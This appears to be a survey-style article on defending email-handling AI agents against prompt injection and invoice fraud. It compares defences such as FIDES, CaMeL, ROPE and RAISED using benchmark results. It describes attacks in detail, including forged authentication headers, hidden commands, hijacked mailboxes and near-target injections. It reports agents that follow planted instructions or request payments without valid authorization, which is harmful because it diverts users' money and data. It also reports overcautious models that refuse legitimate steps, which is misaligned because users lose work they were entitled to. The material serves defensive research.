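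The program doesn't run SPF or DKIM itself, because only the receiving mail server sees the IP address that SPF checks. The server records its findings in a header called Authentication-Results, which for Alice's genuine invoice might look like this:

Authentication-Results: mx.user.example; spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=supplier.example; dkim=pass header.d=supplier.example; dmarc=pass header.from=supplier.example

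The header starts with the name of the server that ran the checks, then gives each result and the domain it applies to. But a header is only text at the top of a message, so before sending an email, a forger can add one that reports three passes. The agent's software must therefore accept only the header that its own mail server added, and that server must delete any such header in incoming mail that already carries the server's name.

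Alice is on the list, so the program admits her genuine invoice. It marks the message with the forged address as suspicious and drops the lookalike message because alice@suppliers.example isn't listed. It also admits the message from her hijacked mailbox, because that message passes every check.

The list also blocks some legitimate mail. The sample entries in the documentation require both SPF and DKIM to pass, so the program would mark Alice's invoice as suspicious if it came through the user's old university address, even though it would pass DMARC. A new supplier's first invoice never reaches the agent, and neither does mail from a listed supplier that hasn't set up authentication. Someone has to look through the quarantine for these messages, which is a small chore for a person who lets a few relatives and colleagues instruct an agent, but a large one for an accounts department that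 regularly hears from new suppliers.

A sender list also accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so accepting a message from Alice means accepting any stranger's words she forwards in it. Once the model has read several accepted messages, the list can't show which one supplied the account number.

### Labels that spread

Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything made from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each text gets an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted. If the agent makes z from x and y, then

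label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means the more restrictive of the two labels, so anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted. Each text also has a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

The software can't tell which words in the input influenced the model's output, so it gives the output the most restrictive label of everything the model has read. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

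- An action with consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted label.
- A message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read.

Suppose the mail tool labels every email as untrusted. Once the model reads the forged invoice, everything it writes is also untrusted, so the program refuses the payment. The stranger's wording makes no difference because the program checks only the labels. But the program refuses to pay Alice's genuine invoice for the same reason. If the model has already read any email, the program even refuses a payment whose details the user typed out in full.

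### Keeping the email away from the planner

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, reduces this problem by using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the invoice, the steps are these:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: find Alice's email, extract the account number and the amount, and pay.
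2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the two values.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a policy function examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A hidden command in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it before anyone opened the email. The command can still make the quarantined model return a different account number. The policy can use the tags to catch this, but if it accepts values from any email, the money still goes to the stranger.

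Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids a payment if its recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If a program breaks the rule, the system returns it to the privileged model with a description of the offending path so the model can try to repair the program. Rules can also require steps to happen in a certain order, such as approval before an action. But the system gives the quarantined model's output the lowest trust level, so the payment rule would block any program that takes the account number from Alice's email, even if she really sent it.

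The tags can also be wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, discusses a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) pointed out. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes and changes it to no only if the invoice mentions a new bank account. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips that step and "approved" keeps its trusted tag, even though the invoice's text decided its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a formal language in which changes to untrusted data provably can't affect any value that counts as trusted. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't yet guarantee this.

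FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model can revise its plan as it works. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner sees only the name of a variable that holds it. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. It can also read the text itself, but then its context, meaning everything in its input, becomes untrusted.

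Software can limit the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. A yes or no carries only one bit, which limits what an attacker can convey, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. An agent could therefore act on whether an invoice is overdue without letting the invoice influence anything else. An account number carries far more than one bit, so this doesn't help with the payment itself.

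With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Edelman and colleagues also used. With policy enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The labels don't stop every leak, because an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

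### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how a developer uses it. The code of each tool that fetches data attaches labels to that data, such as "untrusted" and "public" for a bug report that anyone could have written. The framework then spreads the labels automatically. Each tool that acts declares which labels it accepts, and the framework checks them before the tool runs. The developer can have the framework send blocked calls to a person for approval.

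In Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts bug reports follows a planted instruction, opens a private file and tries to post its contents in public. The framework allows the agent to open the file but then marks the agent's context as private. The posting tool accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the post even though the model followed the planted instruction.

Developers must label their own data sources, and the framework treats anything from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer connects a mailbox and forgets the label, a forged invoice counts as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be reversed. For an agent that reads email, it clearly should be. A missing label would then cause a refused payment, which somebody would notice, rather than a payment to a stranger.

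### Fewer completed tasks or more approvals

Policies based on labels lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that this comparison is unfair. An undefended agent with access to payments would normally ask a person to approve each one, but tests let it act freely, while the defended agent fails whenever the policy blocks a call. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals. If v is the number of calls in a run that break the policy, then

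TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone for approval. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, the paper's improved version of FIDES, gives the planner information about the labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary violations. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

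Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, and it relabels the text as trusted if the user does. If an email contains ten tasks, the user then answers one question instead of ten. But endorsement covers the whole text, so a user who endorses an invoice after reading the visible part would also endorse any hidden instruction in it.

Labels with only two values put Alice's genuine invoice in the same class as the forgery. Costa and colleagues mention a finer label that lists everyone who could have written a text. With such a label, the software could accept an account number from Alice and refuse one from a stranger. It would still need some indication that the user wants Alice to supply the number for this payment.

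### How ROPE matches each detail to a permitted source

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, use the user's request to decide who may supply each detail. ROPE, short for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, accepts three kinds of source, which the researchers call trust anchors:

- **T1** is the user's request, together with identity details that the platform holds, such as the user's own email address.
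- **T2** is content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from Alice's verified address.
- **T3** is the user's own records, such as the bank's log of completed payments.

Before an agent goes into use, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the details an attacker could use to do harm. For a payment, the main one is the recipient. Each sensitive detail gets a default rule.

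| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those in T1 |
| SOURCED | Those in T1 or T2 |
| RECORD | Those in T1 or T3 |
| CONST or ONEOF | One exact value, or one from a short list, based on the request |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the request names the target |
| DEST | Any file path outside protected folders |
| FREE | Anything |

A language model called the router reads each incoming request along with the list of sensitive details, their default rules and trusted facts such as the user's contacts. The router identifies the sources the user pointed to and changes any default that doesn't suit the task. It never receives emails, web pages or any other tool output from the task, so a stranger can't influence it.

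As the agent works, a program called the labeler sorts everything the tools return. It uses only the tool that returned the text and the platform's stamp, which identifies the text's source, and it never reads the text itself. An email stamped with a named sender's verified address goes into T2. Files and web pages have no stamps for their separate parts, so the labeler treats all of a file or page as untrusted unless the platform can trace the whole thing to an authenticated source. In the user's records, only fields that hold the user's own data, such as an order number, count as T3, which excludes product descriptions written by the seller.

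Finally, a verifier checks each call to a tool on the list. It lets the call through only if

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(π(f, p)) for every sensitive detail p

Here f is the tool, xₚ is the value the agent proposes for detail p, π(f, p) is the rule for that detail in this task, and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts at step t. The check doesn't use a language model. The rules stay fixed during the task, but the set of accepted values grows as the agent reads more trusted text. The agent can therefore change its plan during the task, which CaMeL doesn't allow.

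For the rules that depend on an anchor, the value must occur whole in a trusted text. A value v occurs whole in a text c if

c = u v w

where u doesn't end, and w doesn't begin, with a letter, a digit or one of the characters . _ @ + - and the colon. If Alice's invoice gives account 4471029, an attacker's account 447102 doesn't match, because another digit follows it in the text. Exact matching can also refuse honest values. If the invoice prints the account number in groups of four and the agent removes the spaces, the payment fails.

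### The four invoices under ROPE

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice that Alice at supplier.example emailed. The router finds Alice in the user's contacts and lists alice@supplier.example as a source. It keeps SOURCED, the default that Ma and colleagues use for payments, as the rule for the recipient. Suppose also that the mail platform stamps an email and its attachment only if the message passes DMARC and has a valid DKIM signature over the whole body.

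The table shows what happens under this rule and under RECORD, which limits the agent to accounts in the request or the user's records. The forged and lookalike invoices both list a stranger's account.

| Message | Platform's stamp | SOURCED | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, usual account | alice@supplier.example | Pays Alice | Pays Alice |
| Genuine, new account | alice@supplier.example | Pays Alice | Refuses |
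| Forged address | None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lookalike domain | alice@suppliers.example | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hijacked mailbox, new account | alice@supplier.example | Pays the intruder | Refuses |

ROPE deals with the forged and lookalike invoices even if they fool the model. The operator has to choose between the two rules for the hijacked mailbox. RECORD protects the money but stops first payments to new suppliers and legitimate changes of bank, so a person would have to handle those.

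An operator who uses both rules has to keep an intruder's values out of the records. If SOURCED once let a payment to the intruder through, the intruder's account would appear in the payment log, and RECORD might accept it the next time. To prevent this within a task, Ma and colleagues let a tool write a value into a record only if the platform generated the value or the value passed a rule at least as strict as every rule that relies on that record. A payment under SOURCED doesn't meet this condition if RECORD later reads the same log.

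The tables in Ma and colleagues' tests protect the recipient of a payment but not the amount. A hidden line in another email could therefore make the agent pay Alice ten times what she asked for. A developer could add the amount to the tables, but an invoice for "8,000.00" wouldn't match an agent's proposed payment of 8000, so the program would first have to convert both to the same format.

### What the two propositions guarantee

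Ma and colleagues prove two properties of ROPE, which rest on three assumptions:

- **A1:** The platform's stamps are true, so a text stamped with a named source really comes from that source, and everything in T3 is the user's own data.
- **A2:** The records in T3 contain only values of trusted origin.
- **A3:** The developer's list includes every tool that changes something and every detail that could cause harm.

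By the first proposition, every value ROPE accepts for a detail under PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD occurs in the user's request or identity details, in content from a named source, or in the user's own records. To prove this, suppose ROPE accepted a value for such a detail. By A3, the detail was on the list, so the verifier checked it and accepted the value only because it occurred whole in a text from a permitted anchor. By A1 and A2, that text has the origin its anchor implies.

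The second proposition is that rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value. The router never reads that text and the labeler never adds it to an anchor, so the rules and the accepted values stay the same. The wording can still change which calls the agent attempts.

A1 requires more than DMARC provides. The stamp in the example names Alice's full address, but DMARC verifies only supplier.example. The stamp is false if a colleague sends mail as Alice, which her company's server may allow, or if an intruder writes from the hijacked mailbox, and the proof covers neither case.

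The propositions also don't cover whether the user wanted the action. Suppose the message from Alice's mailbox asks the agent to email her the user's customer list. ROPE would allow the email, because her address is in the request and so passes as a recipient, and the default rules don't check the body of an email. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can misuse accepted values in this way. The second FIDES policy would block the email because Alice isn't allowed to read the list.

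### Results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo

The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, and on three of AgentDojo's workplaces. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, and the AgentDojo part has 57 and 389. Each attack case pairs a user task with a task the attacker wants done. The researchers ran four agent models on AgentDyn and three of them on AgentDojo, and compared ROPE with eleven other defences. The table shows some of the AgentDyn results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

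| Defence | Approach | Clean task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Restates the user's request | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| DRIFT | Compares each action with a plan based on the request | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | Hides untrusted text from the planning model | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Progent | Generates a list of permitted calls for the task | 6.7% | 14.6% |
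| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance and tags each value | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Matches sensitive values to permitted sources | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Out of 60 tasks, the agent completed six fewer with ROPE than without it, and 17 fewer with DRIFT. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it can't revise its program after reading a tool's output.

ROPE reduced attack success from 37–62% without a defence to 0.2–0.3% for all four models. Its effect on task completion varied more between models. GPT-4o still completed 84% of the tasks it could complete without a defence, while the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 59%.

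ROPE has less of an advantage on AgentDojo, where users usually say more about what they want. Attacks succeeded 3.7–4.6% of the time, and DRIFT completed more ordinary tasks than ROPE with two of the three models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DRIFT completed 67.2% and ROPE 58.6%, at almost the same attack success rate.

The researchers also had another model rewrite each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. On AgentDyn, the rewriting hardly affected ROPE, as the second proposition would suggest, but it raised attack success against DRIFT with Qwen3-235B from 7.1% to 28.5%. Attacks spread over several emails, files and calendar entries succeeded 71% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini but never against ROPE.

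All four agent models are old, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini dating from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B from 2025. Current models complete far more tasks and resist more attacks, so the results without a defense are a poor guide to an agent a business would deploy today. ROPE's check is the same for any model, and the researchers' record of failures gives some idea of how much it would limit a better one. Across both benchmarks, agents with ROPE failed 215 of 411 ordinary tasks. In 119 of these, ROPE refused nothing, so a better model might succeed. In 83 others, the agent needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written, and ROPE would refuse that value whichever model proposed it.

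In one of those 83, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE couldn't tell the company's account from one an attacker had put there, so it refused. If the company had signed the bill and the platform had checked the signature, ROPE could have accepted the number.

The results also depend on the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than any of the agents. With three cheaper routers, GPT-4o-mini completed only 20–23% of the AgentDyn tasks, and attack success rose to 1.6–5.8% because those routers relaxed too many rules. An operator can forbid the router to relax any default rule. With the cheaper routers, this reduced attack success to zero but also reduced completion to 15–18%. Using the default rules with no router did better than the cheaper routers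 in either setting, with 25% completion and no successful attacks.

### The attacks that still succeeded

Fifty-one attacks with fixed wording succeeded against ROPE, about 1.5% of all the cases across both benchmarks and all models. Ma and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

- **Messages to the user (23).** The agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. The agent called no tool, so ROPE had nothing to check.
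- **Free text sent to a permitted recipient (21).** In most of these, the agent sent a colleague whom the user had named a message with a phishing link in it.
- **Details left to untrusted text (7).** The user's request let an untrusted document supply the sensitive value, so ROPE accepted the attacker's value too.

The first group matters for email because the hidden text Barracuda found in October targeted summaries, which ROPE doesn't check. If a user believes such a summary and types the stranger's account number into a new request, the number becomes part of T1 and ROPE accepts it.

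The second group is hard to prevent because the wording of a message normally doesn't come from a single source. Ma and colleagues think checking such text would require a component that understands what the user wants, which would probably mean putting a language model back into the check. Users can avoid the third group by giving more of the details themselves.

ROPE also needs platforms to tell the agent's software where each text came from. Many platforms already hold this information, for example as verified senders or account records, but Ma and colleagues note that coverage is uneven and that the information must still be available at the tool call. If a mail tool returns only a message's text and discards the Authentication-Results header, ROPE has no stamp to use.

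### Learning from past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids handwritten rules by learning what an agent normally does. It records where the details of each action came from in earlier runs, then uses up to three checks on new actions. First, a small classifier examines the order of the calls and the origin of each value. If the result is inconclusive, a second program checks whether sensitive values have appeared before and come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request and short excerpts of the retrieved text.

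Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent and allowed about 95% of ordinary runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn together. These figures aren't directly comparable with ROPE's completion rates, because Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs instead of letting an agent continue after a block. The agent itself reports where its values came from, so an attack might get it to report a false origin. The classifier partly compensates by searching the untrusted texts for each value.

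Sequeira and colleagues write that Agent-Sentry's judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one except for the account number, which is the kind of forgery in the running example. The judge looks for passages that give orders or claim authority, and a well-made forgery doesn't need any. Adding the mail server's check of the sender would help, because its result doesn't depend on how the invoice looks.

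### Labelling text when a tool decodes it

Labels can also fail when text enters the agent in an unexpected form. An image may contain hidden text that becomes readable only when one of the agent's tools decodes it, and the decoded text may then look like the tool's own output. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes decode-time provenance binding, which labels everything a decoding tool returns as untrusted as soon as it appears. The software that runs the tools signs this label with a secret key and keeps its own record of the untrusted texts that have reached each agent. It checks both the signature and the record before a sensitive call.

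The record is necessary because a compromised agent could act on hidden text but present a genuine, signed "trusted" label that belongs to an unrelated value. The signature would be valid, but the record would show that untrusted text had reached the agent. The signature is needed too, because a program at another company can check it without seeing the record.

In a test with 24 hidden payloads, every attack succeeded against the undefended system, 62.5% got past a keyword scanner, and none succeeded against the new defence. Simple labels without signatures also stopped all 24, but failed when a compromised agent passed the label on. At first the defence let through only 67% of legitimate tasks, because some needed decoded text. That rose to 100% when the researchers added a way to clear a specific text as trusted and log the decision. The defence works only while all messages between agents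 pass through it. If one agent rewrites the hidden instruction in its own words and sends it by another route, the record does not show where it came from.

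## When should an agent act on a request from a verified sender?

After verifying who sent a message, an agent must still decide whether to act on the request. A colleague writing from a verified email address may move a meeting with the user to 3 p.m., because it is the colleague's meeting too, but has no right to change the bank account that the company uses to pay a supplier. If the user asked the agent to fill in a form, the agent may follow a web page's instructions about which button submits it, even if nobody knows who wrote the page.

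Researchers have built tests around this difference. *SudoBench* (2026) includes pairs of cases with the same request, document and tool but a different document author, which changes whether the agent should act. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), the deciding fact is usually in the company's records. For example, when an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, the agent may do so only if the records show that the recipient has passed verification. An honest employee can therefore ask for a payment that company policy forbids.

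A system can also split authority over a payment between roles. One system in *AuthorityLens* (2026) lets a case handler request payments but not approve them, and a payment reviewer approve them but not request them. If the case handler emails the agent to say that a payment is approved, that email does not count as approval, even though it is genuine.

### Three positions on outside text

Under the strictest rule, an agent never follows instructions in third-party content. Taken literally, this would stop it from following a web page's instruction to press a button, so researchers usually relax the rule. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow third-party content to provide information and guidance for a task, but not to authorize a departure from what the user asked.

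Even the softer version needs a way to tell what counts as a departure. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent asked to summarise a bug report. The agent finds that the bug depends on another one and summarises both, which the user would probably welcome. They distinguish this from a harmful injection by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task.

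A second position is that whether the agent should act depends on what the user has delegated. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines "instruction integrity" as the requirement that every action be traceable to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe, the resulting actions are authorized "within the delegated scope". Here too, Alice can set the amount on her invoice but can't ask for the customer list.

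The scope of a request is hard to determine because users seldom spell it out. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to add a comment to a numbered problem report, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that report and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. The software has to infer these limits from one sentence. If the user then asks for a summary of the same report, the software has to work out new limits, and by then the agent may already have read a stranger's text.

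Delegation also doesn't cover text that misleads without giving any instruction. Qu and colleagues treat this separately, as "judgment integrity". Let q be the user's request, d the outside text and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If someone adds text δ that has no bearing on the right answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

CaMeL has been rated as fully enforcing instruction integrity but not judgment integrity, because an agent can reach a bad conclusion without making a forbidden tool call.

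### Who may make a claim about whom

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, propose a third position, in which writers' authority depends on the subject they are writing about. Their example is an agent choosing between two software packages. The publisher of one falsely states in that package's description that the other is no longer being developed. The publisher has forged nothing and given no instruction, but the agent installs that publisher's package.

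Checking whether the claim is true would be hard, so Louck and colleagues check whether the publisher has "standing" to make it. Let s be the verified speaker, u the party the claim is about, and p the kind of claim:

admissible = true, if s = u or s ∈ Authority(p)

admissible = false, otherwise

Authority(p) is the set of parties the platform allows to make claims of kind p about others. For example, a publisher may describe its own package, but only the platform may declare someone else's package obsolete.

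A digital signature did little to stop the attack. Without a defence, one agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. When the description carried a valid signature, the agent still chose the attacker's package in 69 cases, and 36 of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference. Results varied widely between models. In a version where the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never picked the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 picked it 60% of the time.

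Removing the sentences that failed the standing check worked better, reducing the attack success rate from 50.7% to 10.3% across 13 further models. The check flagged only 0.9% of 645 ordinary pairs of product or package descriptions. It can miss claims because it relies on a language model to identify what each sentence is about. By design, it also allows false claims that publishers make about themselves.

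Delegation limits which actions a message can lead to, and standing limits which statements in the message the agent may rely on. An agent that handles payments needs both limits.

| Message | Did the user delegate this? | Does the sender have standing? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague chooses 3 p.m. for a meeting the agent is arranging | Yes | Yes | Book it |
| A colleague says that a supplier has changed banks | No | No | Leave the account as it is |
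| Alice's invoice states the amount due | Yes | Yes | Use it, within the payment limit |
| Alice's invoice says the user's manager has approved it | No | No | Check with the manager |
| An email from Alice's address gives her company's new account | Unclear | Yes | Hold the payment and confirm |

### Agents that ignore useful guidance

Training an agent to distrust tool output can make it safer, but the agent may fail to finish legitimate work. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password without asking for further help. The website sends a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model enters the code and finishes the task. After training against prompt injection, the model stops and asks the user for the code.

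Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to training that includes many examples in which following tool output is wrong and few in which it is necessary. As a result, the model learns to read tool output for facts but avoid acting on it.

Their alternative, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. The copy invents small tasks that require the agent to follow a step found in a tool's output, solves them, and writes injections to plant in the same outputs. A second copy then trains on the tasks, with and without the injections, to minimise

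loss = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for token i when there is no injection, pᵢ is the trained copy's distribution, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The trained copy so learns to behave as if the injection were absent. The useful step is present in both versions, so training does not reward ignoring it.

The table compares RAISED with SecAlign++, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to injected instructions. The comparison uses Gemma-4-12B, a model with downloadable weights.

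| Training | AgentDojo: clean task completion | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: clean task completion | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced task completion on AgentDyn by 16 points, compared with less than two for RAISED. AgentDyn's documents often contain legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow, so the larger loss there fits the researchers' explanation. The loss was smaller with Nemotron-3-Nano, where SecAlign++ reduced completion by only about three points on AgentDyn and slightly improved it on AgentDojo.

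These attacks didn't adapt to the defence, but the results do show that training against injection needn't stop a model from following useful instructions.

### Injections that stay close to the task

An agent that trusts too much can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Most tests of injection plant an instruction unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password during a payment. Gong and colleagues instead study "near-target" injection, where the attacker aims for a result that looks almost right. In one of their banking tasks, the user asks for a regular payment of 50.0, and the attack succeeds if the agent sets it up for 51.0.

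The NTBench benchmark was built from the correct response to each task. A language model proposed changes that would make the response wrong or harmful, and wrote an instruction to bring about each change. Further checks removed changes that left the response acceptable. Experts reviewed 150 of the wrong results chosen for agents and agreed that 98% were real errors.

Seven models faced three near-target attacks and three unrelated attacks, all fixed in advance, at each injection point. For near-target attacks that aimed for a wrong result, the table shows how often at least one of the three succeeded.

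| Model | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: near-target | AgentDyn: unrelated | AgentDyn: near-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 1.0% | 43.4% |
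| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |

Every model did worse against near-target attacks, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist injection. Near-target attacks with harmful goals succeeded less often, at 3–13% of the injection points on AgentDojo and 4–21% on AgentDyn.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted success. A near-target attack usually counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, while an unrelated attack had to pass the original benchmark's test. But the researchers found a similar gap in ten sets of question-answering, summarising and coding tasks, where one model judged both kinds of attack. They also turned reasoning off or set it low for the commercial models, which might resist attacks better with more reasoning.

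Limits on delegation don't prevent this kind of error. The user asked the agent to take the amount from the invoice, so a wrong amount is still within the delegated scope. To catch the error, the agent would have to know that someone other than Alice wrote the line that changed the amount.

### When a trusted sender forwards a stranger's text

Emails often contain the words of several people. Suppose Alice forwards an invoice from her subcontractor and adds a note asking the user to pay the subcontractor directly. Her company's DKIM signature covers the whole message, but she wrote only the note. The user has agreed to pay only Alice's bill, and Alice has no authority to say which account belongs to the subcontractor. The agent should therefore ask the user before paying.

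If the user forwarded the invoice to the agent with the words "please pay this", the user would have delegated the payment, but the account number would still need checking.

Software can't reliably tell who wrote a message by reading it, because anyone can type a line saying that the finance director wrote the next paragraph. If the same text could have come from either of two sources, no rule that looks only at the text can determine which one wrote it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a text claims about its origin, where it sits in the conversation, and what someone has established about its origin by other means.

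A digital signature can show where forwarded text came from. If Alice forwards the subcontractor's email as an attachment with its original headers, the user's software may still be able to check the subcontractor's DKIM signature. If she pastes the text into her message, that signature is lost. The software should then give the whole message no more authority than its least trusted author, at least for payments.

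When one program marks a claim of approval as unverified, the marker can be lost before another model reads the claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) compares models' responses to the same claim with the marker, without it, and with a note that someone has verified the claim. Software can avoid this problem by storing each claim's status outside the text and treating a missing status as unverified.

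### What still helps when the mailbox is hijacked

The intruder in Alice's mailbox passes all the tests so far. The email comes from her real address, the user did ask the agent to pay her bill, and a company is entitled to decide where its payments are sent.

Telling a model that a sender is verified and authorized may make it more likely to act on false claims. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested models on pairs of cases that contained the same claim, true in one case and false in the other. Adding authenticated, delegated authority to the claim raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33–42 points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true. The model was therefore no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Verified identity without delegated authority had no consistent effect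 across three models.

Some protections work without detecting the intruder. The operator can limit how much the agent may pay a supplier in a given period. If the limit is L per week and the company takes w weeks to discover the intrusion, the intruder can take at most L × w. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because the intruder could send many small invoices.

The operator can also limit what an email may decide. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a way to accept a value from an untrusted email only if it is one of n options fixed in advance, so the writer controls at most log₂ n bits. If four supplier accounts are on file, an email could influence which one receives the money but couldn't add a fifth.

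For changes of account, the operator can require a second person. Zhu and colleagues measure such rules by the smallest group of people whose signatures are enough to authorize an action:

κ = min |Q|, over all groups Q that may authorize it

If one signature is enough, κ is 1, and a single hijacked account can authorize a false claim. Requiring signatures from any two of three people raises κ to 2. A program at the payment tool has to enforce the rule, because models may request payments without valid approval. In one experiment, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52% of cases where the proof of authorization was invalid, and Llama did so in 54%. The program blocked all of those requests.

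A second signature helps only if it is independent of the first. An intruder who controls the company's mail server may be able to sign for two employees. A second approver who relies on the email from Alice's address also adds little.

Calling the number in an old contract gives the approver independent evidence. The company can then record the confirmed account, so it needs to call only once for each change of bank, rather than for every invoice.

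### How carefully people read approval requests

Many agents ask a person to approve important actions, but people approve most of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also arranged a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command on the approval screen partway through a coding session.

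Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they might be more careful with their employer's money.

People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task, including 35% of requests to read recent bank transactions.

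Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison between the groups is less certain than the approval rates.

Too many approval requests can lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make the consequences clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated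 approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Even if a user has approved the last fifty payments, the agent should still ask about new accounts.

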